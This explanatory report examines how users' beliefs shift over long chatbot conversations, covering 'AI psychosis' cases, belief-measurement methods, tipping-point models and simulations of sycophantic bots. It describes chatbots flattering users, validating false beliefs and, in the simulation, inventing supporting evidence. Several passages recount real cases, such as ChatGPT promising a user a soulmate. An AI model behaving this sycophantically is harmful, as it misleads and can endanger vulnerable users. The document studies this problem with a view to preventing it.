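# How users' beliefs shift over very long chatbot conversations: trajectories, tipping points and early warnings

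## Why long conversations with agreeable chatbots raise a question about belief

Most people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for practical tasks like finding a recipe, drafting a letter or writing code. But some conversations go on for weeks and run to thousands of messages, and some of these users have become certain of something false, such as that they had made a great discovery, that the chatbot was conscious, or that a soulmate was on the way. Psychiatrists, computer scientists and journalists have collected such cases since 2025, mostly to find out who is at risk and what the chatbot contributed. Much less research has examined how these beliefs develop between the first message and the point where they become fixed.

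### How a chatbot builds a reply

A chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. For the tenth reply in a conversation, the input consists of the company's standing instructions, the user's ten messages and the chatbot's nine earlier replies. Ordinarily, nothing else carries over from one reply to the next.

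The chatbot's mistakes become part of its input, just like everything else in the conversation. If its fourth reply called the user's theory a breakthrough, its fifth is more likely to continue in the same vein than to retract the claim. The chatbot's role can shift in the same way. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes a program that starts every chat as a polite assistant but that a user can lead, knowingly or not, into a very different role. The paper also reports an analysis of 1,319 conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-4o, in which the model adapted its wording to the user's mostly at the first message, while users adapted to the model's wording slowly. That result concerns pronouns and phrasing, not beliefs, but it is a reason to track how users change over long conversations.

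A chatbot's positions can change during a conversation, as well as its style. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models gave substantially different answers, for instance to a moral dilemma, after ten rounds of discussion, where a round is one user message and the reply to it. The conversations this report covers are much longer.

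A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. In current models, it holds about as much as a long book. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or condense the oldest messages. Many chatbots now also have cross-session memory, which stores notes or extracts from earlier conversations and inserts them into the input of a new one. One person whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied built such a memory by hand, pasting the same long message into chat after chat to bring back a particular personality.

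Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer, had used ChatGPT almost daily for a year and a half as a screenwriting tool when its replies changed in April 2025. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Small dates the change to when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Over the following weeks, ChatGPT described thousands of past lives and promised she would meet a soulmate named Aven. Small had doubts and asked more than once whether Aven was real, but the replies grew more insistent each time.

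Memory may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also withdrew an unusually flattering version of the model the same month, and one person's recollection isn't enough to separate their effects. John Torous, director of digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told CBS News that the companies' safeguards may begin to fail after thousands of messages, and suggested resetting the chatbot's memory as a precaution.

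### Where the agreeableness comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says, whether or not it is true. It comes mostly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that follows learning to predict text. In this stage, people rate or compare replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. People often prefer a reply that agrees with them. As the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor put it in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like." The replies people like are often true, but when they aren't, this training still favors them. The word "sycophancy" here describes a pattern in the model's output and does not imply a motive, as it would in a person.

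The flattering version of GPT-4o is the best-known example. OpenAI conceded that, besides flattering people, the update had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It retired GPT-4o altogether in 2026. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. At a constant 6%, a conversation with a thousand replies would still contain about sixty sycophantic ones, and the rate is unlikely to be constant. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm, more than 80% of the chatbot's messages showed markers of sycophancy.

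The two figures don't contradict each other, because OpenAI tested its own models by its own criteria, while Moore and colleagues applied a different definition to conversations that had already gone wrong. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five methods in use, including asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and having a second language model act as judge. None of them measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic, and numbers from different methods are hard to compare, so it is difficult to give a single rate for the models of 2026. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations* covers a narrower test that is more relevant to delusions, a March 2026 study in which Elaine Shen and colleagues gave several versions of ChatGPT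 prompts with psychotic content. Every version produced inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable for clinical or public health use.

### "AI psychosis", "AI delusions" and "spirals"

The press made "AI psychosis" the common name for these cases. It is not a diagnosis, though some researchers use the term. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use it only as a descriptive label. Some of the people affected also use it, including Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced that he and ChatGPT had found a world-changing mathematical theory. Small prefers "spiral". Michigan Public (2026) reported that people around the Human Line Project, the support group Brooks helped found, use both "AI delusions" and "spirals".

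Psychiatrists object to "psychosis" because the word normally refers to a group of symptoms that includes hallucinations and disorganized thinking as well as false beliefs. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London told Scientific American that he and his colleagues examined 17 cases from the media and found clear signs of delusion but none of those other symptoms. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at the same college, told *Wired* that the term was a misnomer and proposed "AI delusional disorder", according to a mailing list post by O'Toole (2025), *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

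Torous objects that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all. He treats psychosis, and he said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that the wave of patients he expected after the first news stories never came. He and two co-authors propose asking what part the chatbot played. It can be a *catalyst*, which sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, or an *amplifier* of existing symptoms. It can also be the *co-author* of an evolving story that encourages risky acts, or the *object* of the delusion. For example, someone developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness.

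The philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, also find the term too broad. They point out that one published definition covers any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after heavy use, so an anxious person who worries more and sleeps less would qualify.

Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions" because the phrase describes a symptom without giving a diagnosis. They call the conversations "delusional spirals", which in research means stretches of conversation in which confidence in a false and outlandish belief keeps growing. The term is handy, but it includes a guess about how confidence changes during a conversation.

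### How many cases there are

The newest systematic count is *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Researchers there searched health records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They kept only records that concerned AI and had a primary diagnosis that included psychosis, which left 73 patients. Three raters read the patients' notes and judged that 28 had experienced AI psychosis, 17 had neutral dealings with chatbots, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

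The study covered 215,712 mental health patients, according to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language account of the study as *JAMA Psychiatry* published it in October 2026. The 28 patients therefore make up 0.013% of the total, or about one in 7,700. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases and as a catalyst in 3. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 in the neutral group. People may be most susceptible early in an illness, though clinicians may also question new patients more thoroughly.

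This is almost certainly an undercount. A case enters the records only if the patient mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down, so people who never see a psychiatrist are missed. A Danish team that searched more broadly got a higher figure. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, it searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38, or about one in 1,400, whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use. But Aarhus University's *New research* lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the common harms, along with delusions.

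OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people a week. The estimate doesn't separate people whom the chatbot made worse from people who were ill anyway and happened to use it. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project after a relative's delusion, has heard from more than 400 people. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* recounts that he began by collecting stories on Reddit. Such volunteered accounts show that the experience occurs and can describe it in detail, but they can't establish how common it is.

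Apparent catalyst cases are rare, but they matter most for the question of how a belief forms because there was no earlier delusion to amplify. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely for a master's thesis and moved on to personal matters. Eight weeks later he was severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard reads the case as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. A single case can't settle that, because intense, sleepless activity of any kind may also be an early sign of mania.

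### Putting a number on a belief

Researchers usually compare belief trajectories by expressing how strongly a person believes a claim as a probability. At 0% the person is certain the claim is false, at 100% they are certain it is true, and at 50% they lean neither way. Someone at 90% should consider it fair to risk $9 to win $1 by betting that the claim is true.

Percentages have a drawback near the ends of the scale, where small differences hide large ones. Moving from 98% to 99% halves the remaining doubt, while moving from 50% to 51% changes almost nothing. The log-odds scale corrects for this. For a probability *p*,

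log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Degree of belief | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 4.6 |

Beliefs below 50% have negative values. For example, 10% is about −2.2. The step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, each independent piece of evidence also adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. An observation that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 2.2, which raises a person's confidence from 50% to 90%. A second one like it raises it to almost 99%.

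A steady rise in a user's log-odds can look like a sudden conversion on a percentage chart, which can mislead anyone trying to spot a real one. Suppose each round of a conversation adds 0.2 to the user's log-odds of holding a belief, starting from a probability of 1%. The first ten rounds raise the probability to only about 7%, but ten rounds in the middle of the conversation raise it from 27% to 73%.

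Researchers can follow a person's rating of one claim from day to day, but the rating has limits. A person who reports 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to set a ceiling. The rating could also miss a broader change. Nielsen and Osler argue that long exchanges with a sycophantic chatbot can shift a person's whole sense of what is real and shared with others, even without any delusional belief. They call this "existential drift".

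### Slide, reverse or tip

Small went to a beach to meet Aven, and nobody came. About a month later, on ChatGPT's recommendation, Small went to meet Aven at a bookstore an hour and a half from home, and again nobody came. Both trips gave Small much the same evidence, but only after the second did the belief collapse and the spiral end. Small's account doesn't show whether the first trip weakened the belief and ChatGPT's replies rebuilt it over the following weeks, or whether the belief hardly changed until the second trip.

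It is also unclear how a user's confidence in a belief rises. It might increase a little with each round, or rise and then fall partway back as doubts return. Or it might pass a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it moves by itself to a new stable level and stays there even if the chatbot stops agreeing. The pattern matters to anyone hoping to intervene. A friend or the company's monitoring software would have weeks to notice a slow rise, but perhaps only an evening to catch a tipping point, and toning down the chatbot afterward might not be enough to reverse the change. The practical question is whether anyone could tell these patterns apart in time to act.

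Surveys before and after the conversations can't show how a belief changed in between. If a user gives a claim a 10% probability at the start of a month and 90% at the end, the belief may have climbed steadily, jumped on day twelve, or risen to 99% and then partly fallen back. A user who went from 10% to 95% and back would show no change. The second survey also comes too late to warn anyone. In the reported cases, nobody surveyed the users beforehand, because researchers learned of them only after the harm was done.

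A series of dated observations, either ratings taken during the conversation or the chat logs themselves, could distinguish the paths. Logs record what a person typed, which is not quite the same as what the person believed, and Moore and colleagues note that the trajectories of long conversations remain understudied. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. They could then place at least some of the messages in time relative to events recorded outside the chat.

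## What a belief trajectory is, what shapes it can take and how it is measured

A belief trajectory is how strongly a person believes one claim at each turn or date, in order. A turn is a single message from the user or the chatbot. Researchers can't observe the strength of a belief directly, so they estimate it from ratings, interview answers and the text of messages. These measures can move in different directions for the same person in the same week.

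### Belief, conviction, preoccupation and text

Suppose a man thinks he has found a new law of physics. His degree of belief is how likely he thinks the law is to be true. His conviction under challenge is how much of that belief remains after someone shows him an error in the derivation. His preoccupation is how much of the day he spends on the law. His messages are distinct from all three, and may include jokes, scenes for a novel and requests for recipes.

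Clinicians measure these separately. *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions*, a pilot study of a training program, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that they were mistaken about their delusion. It also described evidence that clearly contradicted the delusion and asked how they would react. People counted as flexible if they said they would become less sure or give the idea up, and as inflexible if they said they would ignore the evidence or called it irrelevant.

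Whether people concede that they might be mistaken and how they react to contrary evidence can give different pictures of how fixed their beliefs are. *Inflexibility in Reasoning* compared people with delusions, people with depression and a control group, and found no significant difference in whether they conceded that they might be mistaken. But the odds of an inflexible reaction to contrary evidence were about three times as high in the delusion group as in the depression group, and more than seven times as high as in the control group. A chatbot user who types "of course, I could be wrong" may therefore be no easier to persuade than one who doesn't.

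Preoccupation is also partly independent of belief. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* describes a standard interview for delusions with six questions, each scored from 0 to 4. Only one concerns how convinced the person is, so a patient's total score could fall by half without any change in conviction. In the *French version validation of the psychotic symptom rating scales (PSYRATS)*, both preoccupation questions closely tracked a common factor, with loadings of 0.76 and 0.74. The conviction question had a loading of 0.41, so the factor accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in conviction.

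A trajectory also has to follow one claim. A second questionnaire in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* lists 21 unusual beliefs and averages a person's conviction over those they endorse. If someone who holds one belief at 5 out of 5 adopts a second at 2, the average drops to 3.5, even though the first belief hasn't weakened. The pilot study avoided this by following only each person's most strongly held delusion.

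### Asking people for a number

The most direct way to measure a belief trajectory is to ask people to rate their agreement with a claim repeatedly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people discussed claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with a language model. After each of the model's messages, they answered "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

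Such a rating covers one claim at a known moment more cleanly than any other instrument does. But agreement with an opinion isn't quite a probability, so converting a rating of 70 into log-odds requires assuming that it can be treated as one. The scale is also coarse near its ends, and it doesn't measure how preoccupied the person is with the claim or how they would respond to contrary evidence.

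Asking people a question may also change their answer. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* distinguishes a change in the state itself, for example when people start to monitor themselves, from a change in how they report it. Moore and colleagues warn that the repeated questions in the persuasion experiment may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Someone who entered 80 a minute ago may enter 80 again to be consistent, which would understate a real change in belief.

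There is some evidence that asking people for their judgments repeatedly can slow changes in their opinions. *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory* (2020) describes an experiment in which people received the same evidence, but opinions changed more slowly in groups that also gave judgments along the way. The paper explains this with a mathematical model borrowed from quantum physics, but a wish to stick to one's stated view would have the same effect.

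Other studies found little or no effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, concluded that survey researchers can safely ask the same question before and after an intervention. According to a later paper on *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, that conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples. The conclusion also concerns the difference between groups. If the extra questions lowered everyone's rating by five points, that difference would stay the same, but every measured trajectory would be wrong.

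Research on suicidal thoughts is a harder test because the questions are more personal. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* found no upward or downward trend in suicidal thoughts as people answered more questionnaires. But an average can stay flat when the questions affect people in opposite ways. In interviews reported in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some people said the questions had helped reduce such thoughts, and others said the questions had increased them.

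The best way to check whether repeated questions affect beliefs in a chatbot study is to randomly assign some people to give ratings only at the start and the end. If their final ratings match those of people who answered after every message, the questions probably didn't change where beliefs ended up on average, though they could still have changed how beliefs moved during the conversation.

### Labeling messages

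Donated chat logs come without ratings, so researchers label the messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) defines delusion endorsement as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and hypotheticals. A language model applies the label to one message at a time, with the three preceding messages as context.

Each label describes what a user wrote, which may not show what they believe. Someone who is certain of a delusion but only asks the chatbot about a tax return one day will produce no endorsements that day. The share of endorsing messages may therefore depend more on how much a user is thinking about the delusion than on how strongly they believe it. The label also ignores degrees of confidence, so an endorsement at 60% confidence counts the same as one at 99%.

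Then there are plain mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of deserving messages that get one. Judged against the majority view of three human raters, the labels on user messages had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80. The model flagged 15.3% of user messages, which works out as follows for every thousand:

| | Endorses a delusion | Does not | Total |
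|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 103 | 50 | 153 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 821 | 847 |
| Total | 129 | 871 | 1,000 |

The overall count is fairly close, at 153 flags for about 129 real endorsements, because the errors partly cancel out. But the errors still distort the order of events. The labeler misses one endorsement in five, so a run of five endorsements has about a two-in-three chance of showing at least one gap, which a reader could mistake for a moment of doubt. It also flags about 6% of messages that contain no endorsement. After twenty such messages, there is a roughly 70% chance that it has flagged at least one, which could be mistaken for the start of a delusion.

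Grouping messages into blocks helps only somewhat. Suppose a user endorses a delusion in exactly ten of every twenty messages. The labeler will flag an average of about nine per block, but the count will often be from seven to ten. If the errors are independent, the count will fall by three or more between neighboring blocks about one time in nine. A log of 200 messages would probably show at least one such drop, even though the user's rate of endorsement had not changed.

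Label errors can hide real changes too. If the true share of messages endorsing a belief jumped from 10% to 30%, the expected number of flags per twenty messages would rise only from about 2.6 to 5.6, which is hard to tell from noise. Averaging over more messages reduces the noise but makes it harder to see when the change happened. A moving average of 100 messages makes an instant change look like a gradual one spread over 100 messages.

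Labeling errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Mehta and colleagues observed that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play and gradually turn into real belief. If the labeler labels the role-play as belief, it will flag belief often from the first day, which will hide the change. In the earlier chat-log study, Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get their labeler to separate role-play from belief.

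The error rates are uncertain. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, so the label treated as correct often won by two votes to one. Moore and colleagues checked each of their labels on ten flagged messages and ten random ones. Such a sample can make recall look too high, because missed endorsements are all among the unflagged messages, which make up a much smaller share of the sample than of the logs. If the 0.80 comes from a similar sample, the labeler could be missing many more than 26 endorsements per thousand messages.

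### Scoring text with a classifier

A third instrument, DelusionScore, gives each message a score between 0 and 1. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built it from 3,000 Reddit posts, half from forums where people describe experiences such as paranoia or feelings of unreality, and half from forums such as r/Cooking and r/AskPhysics. Software turned each post into 384 numbers representing its content, and a statistical model learned to estimate from those numbers which kind of forum the post came from.

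A smooth score is easy to plot, but a DelusionScore of 0.9 means that the text strongly resembles posts from the first set of forums, not that the writer holds a belief strongly. Someone who writes "I used to feel that everything was fake, and now I know it was panic" might score high while recovering. The man with the new law of physics might score low, because his messages resemble posts on r/AskPhysics.

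The validation figures show that the score is only loosely linked to belief. The classifier was about 93% accurate in telling which set of forums new posts came from. When two people labeled 100 posts by hand, their labels matched the forum type only 80% of the time. On turns from simulated conversations, the score fell into the same range as human ratings 76% of the time. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect topic and does not measure how strongly a person holds a belief.

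This makes DelusionScore more useful for comparing how different chatbots affect the same kind of conversation than for dating one person's change of mind.

### Shapes of change

The shapes below are easiest to define on the log-odds scale. The examples are five successive ratings by a user who starts at 12%.

| Shape | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | Log-odds change by the same amount per turn, apart from noise | 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 |
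| Levelling off | Changes keep the same direction but shrink toward zero | 12, 50, 73, 82, 85 |
| Overshoot with partial return | Belief passes its final level, then settles between its peak and its starting point | 12, 60, 90, 75, 70 |
| Abrupt jump | Nearly all the change falls within a small fraction of the turns, with little change before or after | 12, 12, 13, 87, 88 |

"Nearly all" and "small fraction" need numerical definitions. A researcher might require 80% of the net change to fall within 5% of the turns. Any such cutoff is arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before looking at the data.

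The shape also depends on the scale and on how often researchers measure the belief. A steady drift in log-odds can look like a jump in percentages. A belief that climbs evenly over 200 messages in one evening looks like a jump in daily ratings but a steady drift if it is measured after every message. Saying that someone's belief "suddenly changed" therefore means little without specifying the scale and how often the belief was measured.

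### What a tipping point requires

A tipping point is the threshold beyond which a belief moves by itself to a different stable level. The term describes what produces the curve, so it isn't a fifth shape.

A small model shows what is involved. Suppose a user's log-odds each day are the sum of two parts. One is outside evidence, worth *E*. The other is the effect of yesterday's chatbot replies, which lean whichever way the user leaned. If *p* is yesterday's degree of belief, then

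today's log-odds = *E* + 4(2*p* − 1).

The replies add 4 if the user was certain the claim was true, nothing if the user was undecided, and −4 if the user was certain it was false. The agreeable chatbot supports doubts as readily as beliefs. Now let the outside evidence rise very slowly from −1.1 to 1.1 and then fall back again:

| Outside evidence *E* | Belief while *E* rises | Belief while *E* falls |
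|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | under 1% | under 1% |
| −1.0 | under 1% | 90% |
| 0 | 2% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 99% |
| 1.1 | 99% | 99% |

The tiny step from 1.0 to 1.1 takes the user from 10% to 99%. Undoing that step changes almost nothing, and the belief collapses only when the outside evidence is clearly negative. To claim that a real user tipped in this way, a researcher would need to show four things:

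- *Amplifying feedback.* A change in the user's belief has to come back, through the chatbot's replies, as a further push in the same direction.
- *A gain above the threshold.* The feedback gain is the size of that returning push relative to the original change. In the model it is 2 for someone near 50%, and the threshold is 1. At a gain of 0.5, a nudge grows to twice its size and stops there.
- *Two stable states.* Under identical conditions, the belief must be able to rest at either of two levels and return to that level after a small disturbance. This is bistability. In the model with *E* at 0, the two levels are 2% and 98%.
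- *Hysteresis.* Undoing the cause must not be enough to undo the change.

If the 4 in the formula becomes a 1, the gain falls to 0.5 and the tipping point disappears. The belief is then 84% when *E* is 1.0 and 86% when *E* is 1.1, whether the evidence is rising or falling. Feedback still exaggerates the user's belief, but weakening the evidence now lowers that belief gradually.

The curve alone can't show whether any of the four conditions holds. A jump doesn't prove bistability, because a single very persuasive message can also cause one. If a chatbot shows someone a convincing fake proof, their belief may jump within a minute, then drop just as fast when a friend finds the error. In this case the belief has only one stable state at any time, and it moves a lot because the evidence seems strong.

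Overshoot doesn't imply tipping either. Suppose an exciting message adds 3 points to a user's log-odds, and 2 of those points fade over the following week. The belief rises, falls partway back and settles above its starting point. Fading alone can produce this pattern, without feedback or a threshold.

A true tipping process can also look slow at first. Suppose the user in the model is resting at 10%, and the outside evidence rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and stays there. The belief is only 15% after ten days and 28% after twenty, so anyone watching just the first two weeks would report a gentle drift. On day 24 the belief reaches 93%.

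A belief that persists after the chatbot becomes neutral doesn't prove hysteresis in the strict sense. Someone who has drifted up to 80% confidence by accumulating bad evidence will stay there when the new evidence stops, because they still have the old evidence. After a mild counterargument, this person's confidence drops a little and stays down, while a bistable belief recovers. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to challenge the belief and track what happens next. Chat logs allow this only when a friend or a doctor happened to challenge it.

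### The averaging trap

Researchers often average many people's trajectories to reduce noise, but the average can have a shape that no individual has. If 100 people each jump from 10% to 90% in one step, the first at turn 1, the second at turn 2 and so on to turn 100, the average rises in a straight line by 0.8 percentage points per turn. It reaches 50% at turn 50, although nobody is ever at 50%.

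Shimgekar and colleagues report their results as smoothed average curves and mean slopes. A rising average could reflect a steady increase in every conversation or sudden increases at different times in different conversations.

Dropout can be misleading in a similar way. If half of a group is 20% confident in a belief and the other half is 80% confident, the average starts at 50%. If the doubters all gradually stop chatting, the average rises to 80% without anyone changing their mind.

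Plotting individual trajectories or the spread of beliefs at each turn solves much of this. In the first example, the ratings at turn 50 would form two separate clumps. Aligning everyone's curve at its own largest change before averaging is riskier, because even pure noise has a largest change, and the average of noisy series aligned this way will show a sharp step at the center.

### Finding change points and groups

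A change-point method searches a single trajectory for the moment when its level shifted. The simplest version tries splitting the series at every possible turn, fits a flat line to each side and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. It then checks whether the improvement over one flat line is bigger than chance would produce.

A test for a change point has to compare the two flat segments on either side of the split with a single sloping line as well as a single flat one. If a belief rises in a perfectly straight line, two flat segments account for 75% of its variation, so software that compares them only with a flat line will report a strong change point in the middle of a steady drift. The test also has to allow for the fact that each rating tends to resemble the one before it, because a series that wanders at random often looks like a few distinct plateaus.

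Researchers use clustering methods to look for types of people. In the common k-means method, the researcher chooses the number of groups. The algorithm starts with a guess at each group's average trajectory, assigns every person to the nearest one, recalculates the averages and repeats until nobody changes group. It always returns the number of groups requested, even if the data contain no distinct groups. For example, if people's total change follows a normal distribution, k-means with two groups will split them at the mean into a "low" and a "high" group whose averages lie 1.6 standard deviations apart.

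Moore and colleagues used this method on 84 people who had all discussed the same claim. It produced two groups, one whose beliefs barely moved and one whose beliefs moved a lot and then partly returned. The researchers caution that differences in overall movement largely drove the split. The result shows that people differed in how far their beliefs moved, but it is weak evidence that there are two kinds of believer.

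A stricter analysis would generate artificial trajectories from a single, continuously varying population and check whether the real data divide into groups more cleanly than the artificial data. It would also repeat the clustering on new people. With 84 people and a handful of ratings each, two real types would have to be very different for these checks to detect them.

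## How a rational user can be led to a false belief

A false belief that grows over hundreds of messages may not come from a failure of reasoning. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who applies Bayes' rule without error to every reply. Some of these users still became 99% sure of something false. A simulation also gives the user's exact degree of belief after every round, so researchers don't have to infer the trajectory from ratings or labeled text.

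### One round of the conversation

The conversation is about a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations the true answer is always yes, and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. *The user voices an opinion.* The opinion varies at random in proportion to the user's belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so in 70% of rounds and voices the opposite worry in the other 30%.
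2. *The bot receives two pieces of evidence.* Chandra and colleagues compare them to the day's headlines. Each headline points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. *The bot reports one headline.* An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, accurately. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced, even if the bot has to make it up.
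4. *The user updates their belief* by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, *s*, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. The bot only backs the user's latest remark and has no goal of convincing anyone that vaccines are dangerous. If a user becomes certain of this falsehood, that certainty came from the exchange between the user and the bot.

Chandra and colleagues tested eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1, with 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user's confidence in the falsehood reached 99% at any point.

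The first simulated user is naive, meaning that they take every reply to be impartial. To this user, a headline about a bad reaction is one and a half times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 against 2/5). Each such headline therefore raises the user's log-odds that vaccines are dangerous, which is false, by ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The log-odds must rise by about 4.6 to take the user from 50% to 99% belief, which requires 12 more misleading replies than truthful ones (11 would leave them at 98.9%).

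Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot and became more common as the sycophancy rate rose. The increase was already statistically significant at a rate of 0.1, and at a rate of 1, half of all conversations ended in a spiral. At that rate, the bot's replies carry no information about the world, so the direction of the user's belief depends on the opinions they happen to voice early on.

Chandra and colleagues plotted ten individual trajectories at a rate of 0.8. Some rose quickly toward certainty in the truth, and others fell toward certainty in the falsehood, a split that an average of all ten would not show.

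### The belief level at which users tip

Chandra and colleagues report simulations and give no formula for how far a belief moves in an average round, but their assumptions imply one. If *p* is the naive user's current belief in the truth, then

average change in log-odds = 0.405 × [*s*(2*p* − 1) + 0.2(1 − *s*)].

The first term in the brackets comes from sycophantic replies. These always agree with the user, who states the truth with probability *p* and the falsehood with probability 1 − *p*, so the average push toward the truth is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The second term comes from impartial replies, which are right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, so their average push toward the truth is 0.2.

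The two pushes cancel when

*p* = 1/2 − (1 − *s*)/(10*s*).

This level is a tipping point in the user's own belief: above it, the user drifts toward the truth on average, and below it, toward the falsehood. The same assumptions also give the chance that a user who starts at 50% ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood in a conversation of unlimited length. A limit of 100 rounds lowers this chance somewhat.

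| Sycophancy rate | Tipping point, as confidence in the falsehood | Chance of ever reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | none | 3% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

At a rate of 0.2, a user has to receive six more misleading replies than truthful ones to pass the tipping point. At 0.5, a single misleading reply in the first round puts the user exactly at the tipping point, and at 0.8 the same reply puts them past it.

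A tipping point exists only if the sycophancy rate is above 1/6. If a user is already certain of the falsehood and voices it in every round, then at a rate of exactly 1/6 the sycophantic replies push the user toward the falsehood by an average of 1/6 of a step per round, and the impartial ones push back by 0.2 × 5/6, which is also 1/6. At any lower rate, the average reply favors the truth at every level of belief. Spirals can still happen, but the user must by chance receive 12 more misleading replies than truthful ones.

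The 1/6 figure depends on how clear the evidence is. If each headline were right 90% of the time, the sycophancy rate would have to exceed 4/9 for a tipping point to appear. An agreeable chatbot is therefore more dangerous on questions where honest evidence is weak, such as whether a coincidence has a hidden meaning.

After this tipping point, confidence keeps growing for as long as the conversation lasts, unlike in the previous section's small model, where beliefs settled at one of two levels. But if the bot became impartial after the user reached 99%, the belief would return to 50% after 60 rounds on average, because truthful replies would slowly outweigh the misleading ones.

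The user hesitates near the tipping point, and then their belief changes at a fairly steady rate in log-odds. Random replies cause small reversals, but nothing in the model makes a belief rise and then settle partway back. If real users regularly show that pattern, something outside the model must be causing it.

### What sycophancy rate is realistic

Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate *s* at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on a study that challenged chatbots' answers and counted how often the chatbots changed them. By the formula above, that would put the tipping point between 60% and 54% confidence in the falsehood. But Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* explains that the study's overall figure of 58% includes cases in which the user was right and the chatbot should have agreed. In the model, *s* is the chance that the bot would back the user whichever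 side they took, which may be much lower.

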